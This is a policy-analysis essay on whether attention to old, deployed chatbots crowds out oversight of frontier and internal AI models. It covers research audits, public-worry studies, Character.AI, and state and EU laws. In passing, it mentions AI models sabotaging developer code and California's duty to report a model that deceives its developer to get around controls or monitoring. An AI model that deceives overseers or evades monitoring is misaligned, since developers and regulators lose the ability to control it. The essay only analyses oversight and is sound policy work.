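Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the experiments, so their audit doesn't show whether a newer model would have changed any paper's result. A chatbot that gave bad advice about drug doses in 2024 may have a successor that gives the same advice. The gap measures how far the tested model was from the frontier, and most findings about that model could still hold for frontier models.

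### What researchers leave out

A model's performance also depends on how people run it. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering, and many can search the web or run code. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by METR in which differences in how models were run affected performance on some tasks much more than the model version did.

Few papers include the settings used to test a model. Researchers mentioned in the abstract whether reasoning mode was on in only 2.2% of 1,044 papers on models that have one. In the full text, which was available for fewer papers, the figure was 21.2%. They reported whether a model had tools in 5.6% of the cases where it could have used them, and in 1.2% of cases they reported every applicable setting.

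To learn whether a fault in an older model survives in a stronger one, researchers need to run the same test on both, with the same settings. Often the older model is no longer available. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology published since 2018. About a third of those that used a closed model (one that outsiders can reach only through the company) relied on at least one that its maker has since shut down. Researchers gave the exact version in only 14% of their mentions of closed models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, avoid the shutdown problem.

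Researchers also tend to state their conclusions too broadly. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) draw a conclusion about "AI" or language models in general when the study tested particular models. The odds of an abstract doing so rose by about 23% a year. In fields where one would expect a comparison with human performance, 8.9% of papers combined three faults: a gap of at least 12 points, missing or minimal settings, and a general conclusion about AI without any human comparison. Under a looser definition, the share is 36.8%.

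These broad claims could reduce scrutiny of stronger models even if nobody moves any money or staff. A legislator who reads that AI "struggles with legal reasoning" may see little reason to pay for testing what the newest systems can do. But a frightening result from an old model could instead increase support for testing. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't study what readers conclude, so their work doesn't show which effect is larger.

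### Company research and the stage of a model's life

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found too little work on deployed products, even though the literature is full of tests of old chatbots. The study collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, drawn from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A keyword search followed by a check with an OpenAI model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. An AI model then sorted these into eight categories by title and abstract.

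Company research had increasingly concentrated on alignment (getting models to behave as people intend) and on testing and evaluation. Strauss and colleagues regard both as mostly pre-deployment work. Company work on bias had declined, leaving the subject mainly to universities, and work on how products affect their users had been scarce throughout. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers touched on any of them.

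Both findings can be true because the two studies measure different things. Gringras and Salahshoor measure how strong the tested model was. Strauss and colleagues ask which stage of a model's life the research is about, so work can count as "pre-deployment" even if the researchers had no access to an unreleased model. The Anthropic experiment in which AI agents repaired faults in small open models would count as alignment research, although those models were far from the frontier. A hospital that tests GPT-4o on its patients' questions in 2026 is studying a product that is both deployed and old.

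The two studies also cover different researchers. Many of the papers covered by *Frontier Lag* test a chatbot on a job in medicine, teaching or law. Strauss and colleagues look only at eleven leading institutions, five of which build the models themselves.

The growth of pre-deployment research is weak evidence that companies examine their hidden models more closely. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, so their count misses much of the testing of new models. Companies can also test more while publishing less. Strauss and colleagues note that published output seems to have fallen between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding papers back for competitive reasons.

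The sorting is also rough. Each paper could go in only one category, and several papers on flattery and persuasion by chatbots ended up under alignment. When Strauss and colleagues had two AI models look more closely at the testing papers, between 15% and 35% dealt substantially with deployed systems, and many were hard to classify.

Strauss and colleagues offer several reasons why evidence of harm goes unpublished. Companies hold the user logs and incident reports that would show harm, but publishing them could hurt sales or help someone suing the company. Outside researchers would publish, but they lack the data even for released products. Either problem can leave a model neglected, regardless of how much scrutiny other models get.

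The other cause they give is closer to crowding out, but in the reverse direction. They argue that a philosophy focused on human extinction has drawn company research away from present dangers and towards speculative ones. As evidence, they describe the origins of alignment research and the influence of particular thinkers and institutes, but they do not show that people or money moved from one subject to the other. The share of research on bias would also fall if companies hired many alignment researchers without dismissing anyone.

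### The missing audit of safety papers

Gringras and Salahshoor measured how strong the tested models are in research on practical applications, but nobody seems to have done the same for safety research. Such an audit would bear most directly on the crowding-out claim, because testing whether a chatbot can pass a law exam provides little evidence about whether a stronger model would sabotage its developer's code.

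Studies of research topics provide only limited evidence on this question. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that interpretability, the study of how models work internally, fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on robustness, defences, threats and controlling models' capabilities rose from 18% to 60%. The paper links the growth of red-teaming and safeguards to the deployment of chat models. This fits the idea that released products attract research, but the number of interpretability papers could have grown even as their share fell.

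Of the papers published since 2023 that Dong and colleagues examined, 53.6% used at least one open-weight model. Those models were small, with a median size of 8 billion parameters. Safety researchers outside companies probably use similar models, since much of their work appears in the same field. If so, the value of their papers for frontier models depends mostly on whether the findings carry over.

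*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) argues that small open models can stand in for large closed ones, citing two studies in which safety methods developed on small models transferred to larger ones. Like the Anthropic experiment, these studies provide evidence about repairing faults, not about finding new ones.

### Why researchers test older models

Publication delay is the most obvious explanation. A test may use the best model available and still look dated when the paper appears. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, examined 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. For about half, they could measure the time from the release of the newest model named to the paper's publication. The average rose from four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in mid-2026.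 It would have reached about 33 months if researchers had kept to the 2023 mix of models.

Randomised trials were further behind than most other kinds of study. Allowing for publication date, they tested models about 14 months older than ordinary empirical studies did. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this gap to the choice of model rather than the slowness of trials. They found that 62% of trials used a model family whose maker had stopped updating it, compared with 16% of preprints (papers posted before peer review). Among studies of model families that still receive updates, trials were no further behind than the rest.

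Drawing conclusions from that comparison is risky because it treats each study as having tested the latest version of its model family on sale at publication, whichever version the researchers really used. A trial that tested the first GPT-4 and took two years to appear would count as a trial of the newest GPT-4 at publication, so the delay would disappear from the data. A trial that began with GPT-3.5 in early 2023, when that was an ordinary choice, would count as if the researchers had chosen an abandoned model. The comparison also includes only 22 trials. Delay could still explain much of the lag.

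Publication delay makes scrutiny arrive late but doesn't crowd out testing of newer models, since a finished paper waiting for review takes no time away from testing them. A long trial of an old model is a partial exception, because it occupies people who might have tested something newer.

Price is a better candidate. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, studied which AI models scientists use as research tools. They found that by 2024 the average model developers built was 6.9 times as large as the average model scientists used, and suggested cost and technical difficulty as a plausible reason. But a biologist who needs to sort pictures of cells may have no use for the largest model, so this gap is a poor measure of what scientists can afford.

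Dong and colleagues found that a few institutions account for most use of open models above 70 billion parameters. Use of small open models is less concentrated, which makes sense if large models need expensive hardware. Use of closed models, which run on the developer's computers, had the weakest link with a country's wealth. Hardware therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than usage fees, at least between countries.

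Whether price leads to crowding out depends on what the researchers would otherwise have done. Suppose a group with a fixed budget of $1,000 spends it all on 10,000 questions to a cheap model, but would otherwise have put 1,000 questions to the best one. The cheap model has crowded out the better one. If a group could only afford to use a free chatbot, giving up that study would not lead to more testing of the stronger model.

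Many researchers can study weaker and stronger models together. At the three main language-technology conferences since 2023, 69% to 72% of papers used an open-weight model and 57% to 63% used a closed one, so at least a quarter used both. Adding a model to an automated test can take little extra work. However, these counts include models that researchers used only as tools, and a closed model can be an old one rather than one of the strongest.

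Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that funders should pay for access to frontier models. This would also help test whether work on weaker models crowds out work on stronger ones. If researchers with the extra money tested stronger models and kept testing the weaker ones, then price, rather than their work on weaker models, had kept them from testing the stronger ones.

Habit may also affect which models researchers test. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) observes that researchers often leave the choice between closed and open models unexamined and undocumented. Among the early 2026 papers in *Frontier Lag*, the strongest model tested was most often GPT-4o, followed by GPT-4. A researcher who picks a familiar model by default does put effort into it that could have gone to a newer one, but a reviewer could often correct this by asking for one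 more model. Dong and colleagues warn, however, that reviewers who expect the newest models can hold back sound work.

Lack of access to unreleased models explains none of the 10.45-point gap, because the frontier in that calculation is always a public model. It creates a further gap that the audit leaves out. Trišović and colleagues found that developers never released 26% of the 1,629 models in their database. Apart from the few professional evaluators to whom companies have granted access, outsiders could not have tested these models, so their failure to do so is not a result of crowding out.

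## Surveys, experiments and records of public and political attention

Public worry about AI affects how much companies and governments spend on testing models, so crowding out could begin with public opinion. If alarm about chatbots leaves people less alarmed about stronger systems, politicians will feel less pressure to require testing of those systems. Researchers have studied whether worry about one problem reduces worry about another, mostly on subjects other than AI, and public records show where grants have gone and what new laws cover.

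### Headlines about extinction and headlines about present harms

The closest experiments on AI tested for distraction in the opposite direction. Critics often complain that talk about existential risk, the danger that AI could kill everyone or permanently escape human control, distracts from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this complaint in three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

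Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group on existential risk, another on present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and the third on AI's benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across topics.

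Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. The first study asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question might mix up how probable an outcome is with how serious it would be. The second study therefore asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact if the outcome occurred, and the third study used all three questions. The existential headlines changed the ratings, compared with the control group, as follows:

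| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. Both effects in the first row and the 0.18 in the second remain significant after the correction. The fall of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly misses the usual cut-off for significance.

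The third study, with 4,800 participants, did not find that fall. Its published figures imply a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 0.4 for the same effect, so any distraction was probably no more than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The second study differed in two ways that might matter: half its participants were British, and each participant rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them.

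Headlines about existential risk clearly increased concern about present harms only in the first study, so Mowshowitz overstates the results in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* when he treats the increase as clear in general. Hoes is more cautious than Mowshowitz's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

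The crowding-out claim depends on the opposite effect, in which reading about present harms makes people worry less about far stronger AI. The experiments could have measured this effect, because one group read only about present harms and participants also rated existential risks, but the article's main text gives no estimate of it. Another researcher could estimate it from the data Hoes and Gilardi have published.

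An effect in one direction doesn't imply the same effect in the other. A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's post argued that people who want to halt the development of stronger AI would prevent many present harms along the way. But people who think a chatbot's racism is the real problem will look for a way to fix the racism, the commenter argued, and may draw money and talent away from research on controlling stronger systems. The commenter gave no evidence that this has happened, and the argument is about campaigners rather than ordinary newspaper readers. Narayanan similarly distinguishes distraction in individual opinion, which these experiments measured, from distraction among the coalitions that lobby governments.

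Even an estimate in the right direction would be only indirect evidence about unreleased models. Extinction is a possible future event, and someone can fear it greatly without knowing that companies already use unreleased models internally, and so never ask who is testing them. The participants also answered right after reading five headlines, which is very different from seeing a scandal in the news for months.

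### Finite worry and finite attention

The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people have limited emotional resources for worrying, so when one threat worries them more, others worry them less. The "finite pool of attention" hypothesis holds that attention is also limited, so people who follow one threat more closely follow others less. The difference matters because someone can stop reading about a danger and still fear it.

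The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test both by suddenly adding a large new worry. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tracked worries and attention in the United States, Italy and China. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an early poster of the work, describes about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As COVID-19 took up more attention, people paid less attention to climate change, but they did not worry about it less. People whose worry about COVID-19 rose also tended to worry more about climate change. This doesn't prove that one worry caused the other, because a generally anxious period could raise both.

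For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and the participants considered it a bigger threat than COVID-19. The Psychologist reports that the same team also examined around 124 million UK tweets and found that climate change came up less often during the pandemic, so attention again fell without a matching fall in worry.

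Other results fit the worry hypothesis better. Tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anger as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence mixed and cites work in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts. Tweets are a weak measure of worry, though, because the news influences what people post. The surveys that asked people directly are better evidence, and they mostly count against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry.

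People might still worry less about a threat after it has been out of the news for a long time, because attention seems to make threats look worse. University of Colorado Boulder's *Waning attention climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes an experiment by the psychologist Kellen Mrkva in which people who directed their attention to a threat a few times, for a few seconds each, came to see it as more severe. Mrkva also found that Google searches for the 12 issues in the research fell sharply as coverage of the coronavirus grew. Sisco and colleagues' main surveys covered only nine months, which may be too short to show a decline in worry.

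The pandemic is also an imperfect guide to how attention to one danger of a technology affects attention to another. On Twitter and in the news, attention to COVID-19 went with less attention to climate change and terrorism but more to unemployment and the economy, which the pandemic affected. A scandal about a released chatbot could likewise lead reporters to ask what other AI systems the company has. This is more likely if the company also has a stronger internal model, and much less likely if it only makes companion chatbots.

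Limited attention is the more serious problem for scrutiny, because a committee that spends its hearing on chatbots can't use that time to question a company about its internal systems.

### Concern and willingness to act

Surveys from 2025 suggest that many people worry about AI but few see it as an urgent problem. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. People were therefore about as likely to worry about future AI as about what chatbots were already doing. But when asked to name important problems, they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

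People rank AI dangers quite differently when they have to choose between them. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time.

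Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Existential risk came last overall and ranked last or second-last in most groups, although it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. In focus groups, people repeatedly brought up the deaths of the teenagers Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine as examples of the worst that AI could do.

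The experiment forced people to choose between messages, so it doesn't show that concern about children displaces concern about extinction. Someone willing to sign a petition on each of the six themes would still have to call one message the least compelling. The experiment also relies on people's predictions of what would move them to act, which may be wrong. The finding is more useful for predicting which bills politicians will find popular than for learning how one concern affects another.

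Trippenbach and colleagues want to use everyday worries to build public demand for AI regulation. They argue that campaigns about jobs and children can make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for measures against its larger risks as well. This plan depends on the total budget for oversight growing substantially in response. As evidence, they report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction warnings of 2023, then rose in late August 2025 when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. But people who search for regulation after reading about a suicide probably want safer chatbots, and their interest may not extend to models they have never heard of.

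### Character.AI

Character.AI shows how much official effort a visible product can attract. Former Google researchers founded the company in 2021, and its users create characters with distinct personalities and chat with them. Several families sued, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

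Character.ai changed its product under this pressure. Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, reports that the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025 and announced further measures in 2026 for users who express thoughts of self-harm. On 12 October 2026, the company began bankruptcy proceedings to sell itself. Its notice, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), cites "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" but does not specify how much each contributed.

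The sale then caused another dispute because the company planned to include users' chats. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* that these included the chats of 2.1 million minors. A bipartisan group of attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the bankruptcy court to protect the data. In early December, Character.AI announced a buyer and said the transfer would exclude the accounts and data of users under 18.

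Almost none of this work could have gone into testing a stronger model, because state privacy lawyers have no access to one. But if an attorney general's small technology team also has to enforce a law on frontier models, a long dispute over a bankrupt company's chat logs will delay enforcement of that law.

The carry-over varies a great deal within this case. A dispute about who may buy old conversations provides no information about a stronger model, but the suicide cases could if they lead companies to build tests of how a model responds to someone in distress.

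### Grants and laws

In spring 2023, attention surged in the other direction, towards the risks of the strongest models. An open letter called for a pause in training them, and leading researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Some evidence suggests that this did not take resources from work on present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. The foundation's previous grant to the League, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years. President Biden's executive order on AI that October also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses.

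The one exception was Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other national and international processes could handle present harms better. These records rule out a collapse in support for work on present harms, but not a smaller loss. ChatGPT had made every subject related to AI more prominent, so the Algorithmic Justice League might have received even more money without the discussion of extinction.

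American state legislatures provide a better record of attention to visible products, since they have recently passed many laws on chatbots. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) attributes legislators' interest in chatbots to recent court cases and to incidents in which chatbots allegedly encouraged suicidal thoughts in young people. The Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) reports that legislators in 34 states had introduced 98 chatbot-specific bills by early 2026. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* names six states with new bills on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

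The difference in enacted laws is also large. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, gives these counts:

| | 2025, whole year | 2026, to 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| All AI laws | 159 (121 by 1 July) | 109 |
| States that enacted any | 46 (39 by 1 July) | 29 |
| Companion-chatbot laws | 2 | 14 |
| Frontier safety laws | 2 | 1 through the legislature, in Illinois |

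There seems to be no similar count of enforcement actions.

The number of chatbot laws rose sevenfold while the total fell slightly. At first sight this looks like crowding out, because legislatures did not simply add the new laws to their usual output. The same pattern appears in Tennessee, where legislators introduced a bill on frontier models but the one they enacted was on chatbots. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by the startup lobbying group Engine, says the law makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support.

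But frontier laws did not decline. California and New York finished theirs late in 2025, so neither was in force by July of that year, whereas Illinois had passed its bill by July 2026. Even in 2026, only 13% of new AI laws were about companion chatbots, so if frontier bills failed for lack of legislative time, the other 87% took up more of it. Chatbot laws are more likely to have crowded out laws against algorithmic discrimination, since Babwah Brennen describes a near total collapse of broad protections of that kind. But chatbots may not be the cause there either. Colorado replaced the best-known such law, and Engine points to sustained legal and political pressure, including a lawsuit that the federal Department of Justice joined.

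Federal policy could also explain why chatbot laws did so much better than frontier laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order exempted child safety. Legislators who wanted to legislate on AI in 2026 therefore had good reason to choose bills about children and chatbots, even if frontier models worried them more. Babwah Brennen thinks that child safety would have attracted a lot of attention anyway, but that the order may have influenced which subjects states chose.

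Counting laws also makes the imbalance look larger than it is. Two frontier laws might lead to more scrutiny than fourteen chatbot laws, because few companies build frontier models and one large state can influence how all of them behave. Engine reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and described such laws as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows. A chatbot law mostly protects residents of the state that passed it, so legislators in every state have reason to write their own.

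Rules on one subject can sometimes help rules on the other pass. Connecticut's 2026 law combined rules for chatbots and young users with protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers. The more popular chatbot rules may have helped the whistleblower protection pass, though Connecticut did not require frontier developers to assess risks or report serious incidents. In California, a pending bill would require risk assessments of companion chatbots before release. This would give the state some experience in supervising tests, but the tests would be of products that the public can already see.

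More chatbot laws passed while few frontier laws did, but we can't tell from these counts how many frontier laws would have passed without the chatbot scandals. The scandals might have used up time that legislators would have spent on frontier models, or they might have led legislators who had ignored AI to take it up. Both could happen at once in different states.

A better test would compare states whose legislators were already equally interested in frontier models, some where a chatbot death then became a local scandal and some where none did. If frontier bills stalled mainly in the states with a scandal, especially those with short legislative sessions, the scandals would be the likely cause. If the bills advanced faster in the states with a scandal, attention to chatbots would have helped. Researchers would need to track hearings and staff time as well as laws, since a committee can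 drop a frontier bill before any vote.

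## Laws and agreements: duties tied to release and duties that reach internal use

If the duties in a frontier AI law begin at release, they never apply to a model that stays inside the company. Kwon and Casper examined five sets of American and European rules from 2025 and found gaps in the oversight of internal models under all of them. The five were the EU's AI Act, the Code of Practice that accompanies it, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025.

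### Scope, timing and information

The federal bill best illustrates unclear scope. It would require anyone developing an advanced AI system for use in commerce to take part in a government evaluation programme, but its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when the developer gives access to someone outside the company. A company that trained a very large model solely to automate its own research would arguably have to take part. If it refused, the ban would have no effect, because the company would not be deploying the model as the bill defines deployment.

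Another gap comes from checking compliance at a single point in time. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses an internal model in January. In February it trains the model further every day, connects it to new tools and changes how staff use it. The company decides for itself which changes are big enough to disclose, and it judges each of these too small. By March the model may be much more capable than it was when assessed, but the company has disclosed none of the changes.

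Regulators also have trouble learning which internal systems exist. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand a model's code, training data and weights, but officials would have to know whom to ask. A company could break the law for years by running a powerful internal system without taking part. Officials would probably find out only if an employee told them or the company released the model.

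These examples show what the wording allows, but Kwon and Casper report no case of a company exploiting it. They wrote in January 2026, when SB 53 had just taken effect and the RAISE Act had not yet done so. The texts also differ from their summary in a few places that matter for internal models.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets separate duties for training, internal use and release. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million, it is a large frontier developer and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

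The framework applies to all the company's frontier models, released or not. It must describe how the company protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its safety assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The company must follow the framework.

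The act doesn't define "extensively". Anthropic's extensive use of Mythos Preview might have started on the day its staff got an early version, or only once many engineers depended on it. The company makes that judgement, at least initially.

Large developers have a separate duty to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Kwon and Casper describe these reports as quarterly, but the law also allows "another reasonable schedule", which the company chooses and tells the office about in writing. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the public cannot obtain the summaries under the state's public records law.

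When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card with this information meets this requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this public report with the disclosures under the EU's AI Act, which go directly to regulators.

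Release here includes access for selected customers, so the partner programme for Mythos Preview seems to count. It excludes access given to outsiders mainly for evaluation, which helps outside scrutiny because a company can let METR test an internal model without having to publish a report on it.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority such as the police within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. This duty covers unreleased models, and the reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. But theft of a model's weights, METR's clearest example of a danger that exists before release, counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. A company would therefore not have to report the theft of its strongest unreleased model under this provision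 if the theft had not yet led to anyone being hurt.

Even if no one is injured, the company must report a model's deception if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and materially increased catastrophic risk. This provision is the most relevant to internal AI agents, but it depends on the company noticing the deception.

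Only the state's attorney general can sue over violations of these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the amendment adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so companies have no duties under it as of early December 2026.

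The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is stricter than California's act in some ways. Companies will send their summaries on internal use to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They will also do this every three months by default, but the office has to agree to any other schedule. The office can share the summaries with other government bodies, while California's act expressly allows this only for incident reports and whistleblowers' reports. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

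Large developers will also have to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, which partly solves the problem of officials not knowing whom to ask. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires the office to publish a list of the companies that have filed. The filing covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, with no list of models, so officials will know which companies to question but not what they are running internally.

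The office can make its own rules, which Wiley notes could include additional reporting requirements. It could therefore ask for more than summaries, if it has staff who can interpret the answers. Crowding out is also less likely because the large developers will pay the office's costs and it has only one law to administer, so it does not have to drop a frontier case when a chatbot scandal breaks. The attorney general, who enforces most of the act in court, could still have to choose between the two.

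The RAISE Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. This limit matters more for internal models, because a popular chatbot will have users in New York wherever its maker is based, while a model that engineers build and use entirely in California may fall outside the law. The Act also lacks the whistleblower protections in SB 53, even though employees may be the only people outside management who know that an internal model is dangerous.

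### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Whether they cover models used only internally depends on how one reads several provisions together, and Kwon and Casper note that important boundaries are untested.

The act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which seems to include internal deployment. For the underlying models, though, it refers only to "placing on the market". Under a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the act, a company's own model should count as placed on the market when the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that the act would cover most internal models doing real work, since companies normally connect them to tools and infrastructure first.

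Systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research are exempt. Kwon and Casper think this exemption covers, for example, a model that researchers build to study how deception arises, but not one that speeds up work on the company's next product.

The Code of Practice adds detail for developers that sign it. They must assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and evaluate the model again after certain changes, such as an increase in computing power or new tools. This should catch changes between fixed reporting dates, but the company decides whether its earlier safety case has been "materially undermined". A long series of small changes might never seem large enough to require a new evaluation.

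The Code also distinguishes between a safety framework, which outlines the company's procedures, and a Model Report, which includes detailed test results. Kwon and Casper say that for purely internal models, regulators mainly get the framework, because a company must write a Model Report only when it places a model on the market. This claim is hard to reconcile with their reading of the recital. If putting an internal system into service means that its model counts as placed on the market, the company should owe a Model Report too. A company that wanted to disclose little would presumably argue for the narrower reading.

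The main duties under the three regimes compare as follows:

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Duties that can begin before release | Published safety framework | Published safety framework and registration | Safety framework and risk assessment throughout the model's life |
| Report on internal use | Summary of risk assessments | Summary of risk assessments | Safety framework; duty to write a Model Report unclear |
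| How often | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Updates after material changes |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU regulators |
| Public access to internal-use reports | No | No | Disclosures go to regulators |
| Report at release | Public | Public | Model Report to regulators |
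| Serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Reporting throughout the model's life |

### What a report on internal use should contain

The laws leave companies a lot of freedom over what to write about internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a single standard for a report that would satisfy all three regimes. It is mainly for companies' safety and evaluation teams, and secondarily for regulators and auditors.

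They read the EU Code more broadly than Kwon and Casper do. In their view, all three regimes require companies to plan for the risks of internal use and to produce reports on their safeguards and the risks that remain. If European regulators agree, the gap between internal and released models in the EU is smaller than Kwon and Casper suggest.

Their main recommendation is that a company write a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing that the model is safe to use in that way. Reports on a fixed schedule can easily miss this moment. If Anthropic had sent California a summary just before its six weeks of internal use of Mythos Preview, and the next one three months later, the office would have learned about the model from the public announcement.

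Maheshwari and colleagues also suggest that the report can generally concentrate on the most capable or highest-risk internal model. This limits the work and directs a company's limited staff to the model that needs them most. But a weaker model with unusually wide access to the company's systems could get too little attention, so the definition of "highest-risk" has to include what a model can access as well as how capable it is.

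They propose that information about insider threats should go mainly to regulators, in confidence. That is sensible, since a public account of which staff could misuse a model would help anyone planning to do so. But confidential reporting doesn't solve the problem of verification. Kwon and Casper point out that both state laws require summaries rather than the underlying test data, and neither gives regulators an independent way to check them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but to enforce that ban, officials need some reason to suspect that a statement is false.

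### Federal drafts that would override the states

Congress could replace the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would block certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* says the ban would cover state laws "targeting the development of AI models". Federal law would instead require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

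That wording could affect the two kinds of state law very differently. SB 53 and the RAISE Act govern companies that train frontier models, so the draft would clearly seem to cover them. Most chatbot laws govern how a finished product treats its users, and many would probably stay in force. If the federal disclosure duty began only at release, the draft would eliminate the reports on internal use while leaving much of the states' regulation of visible products in place.

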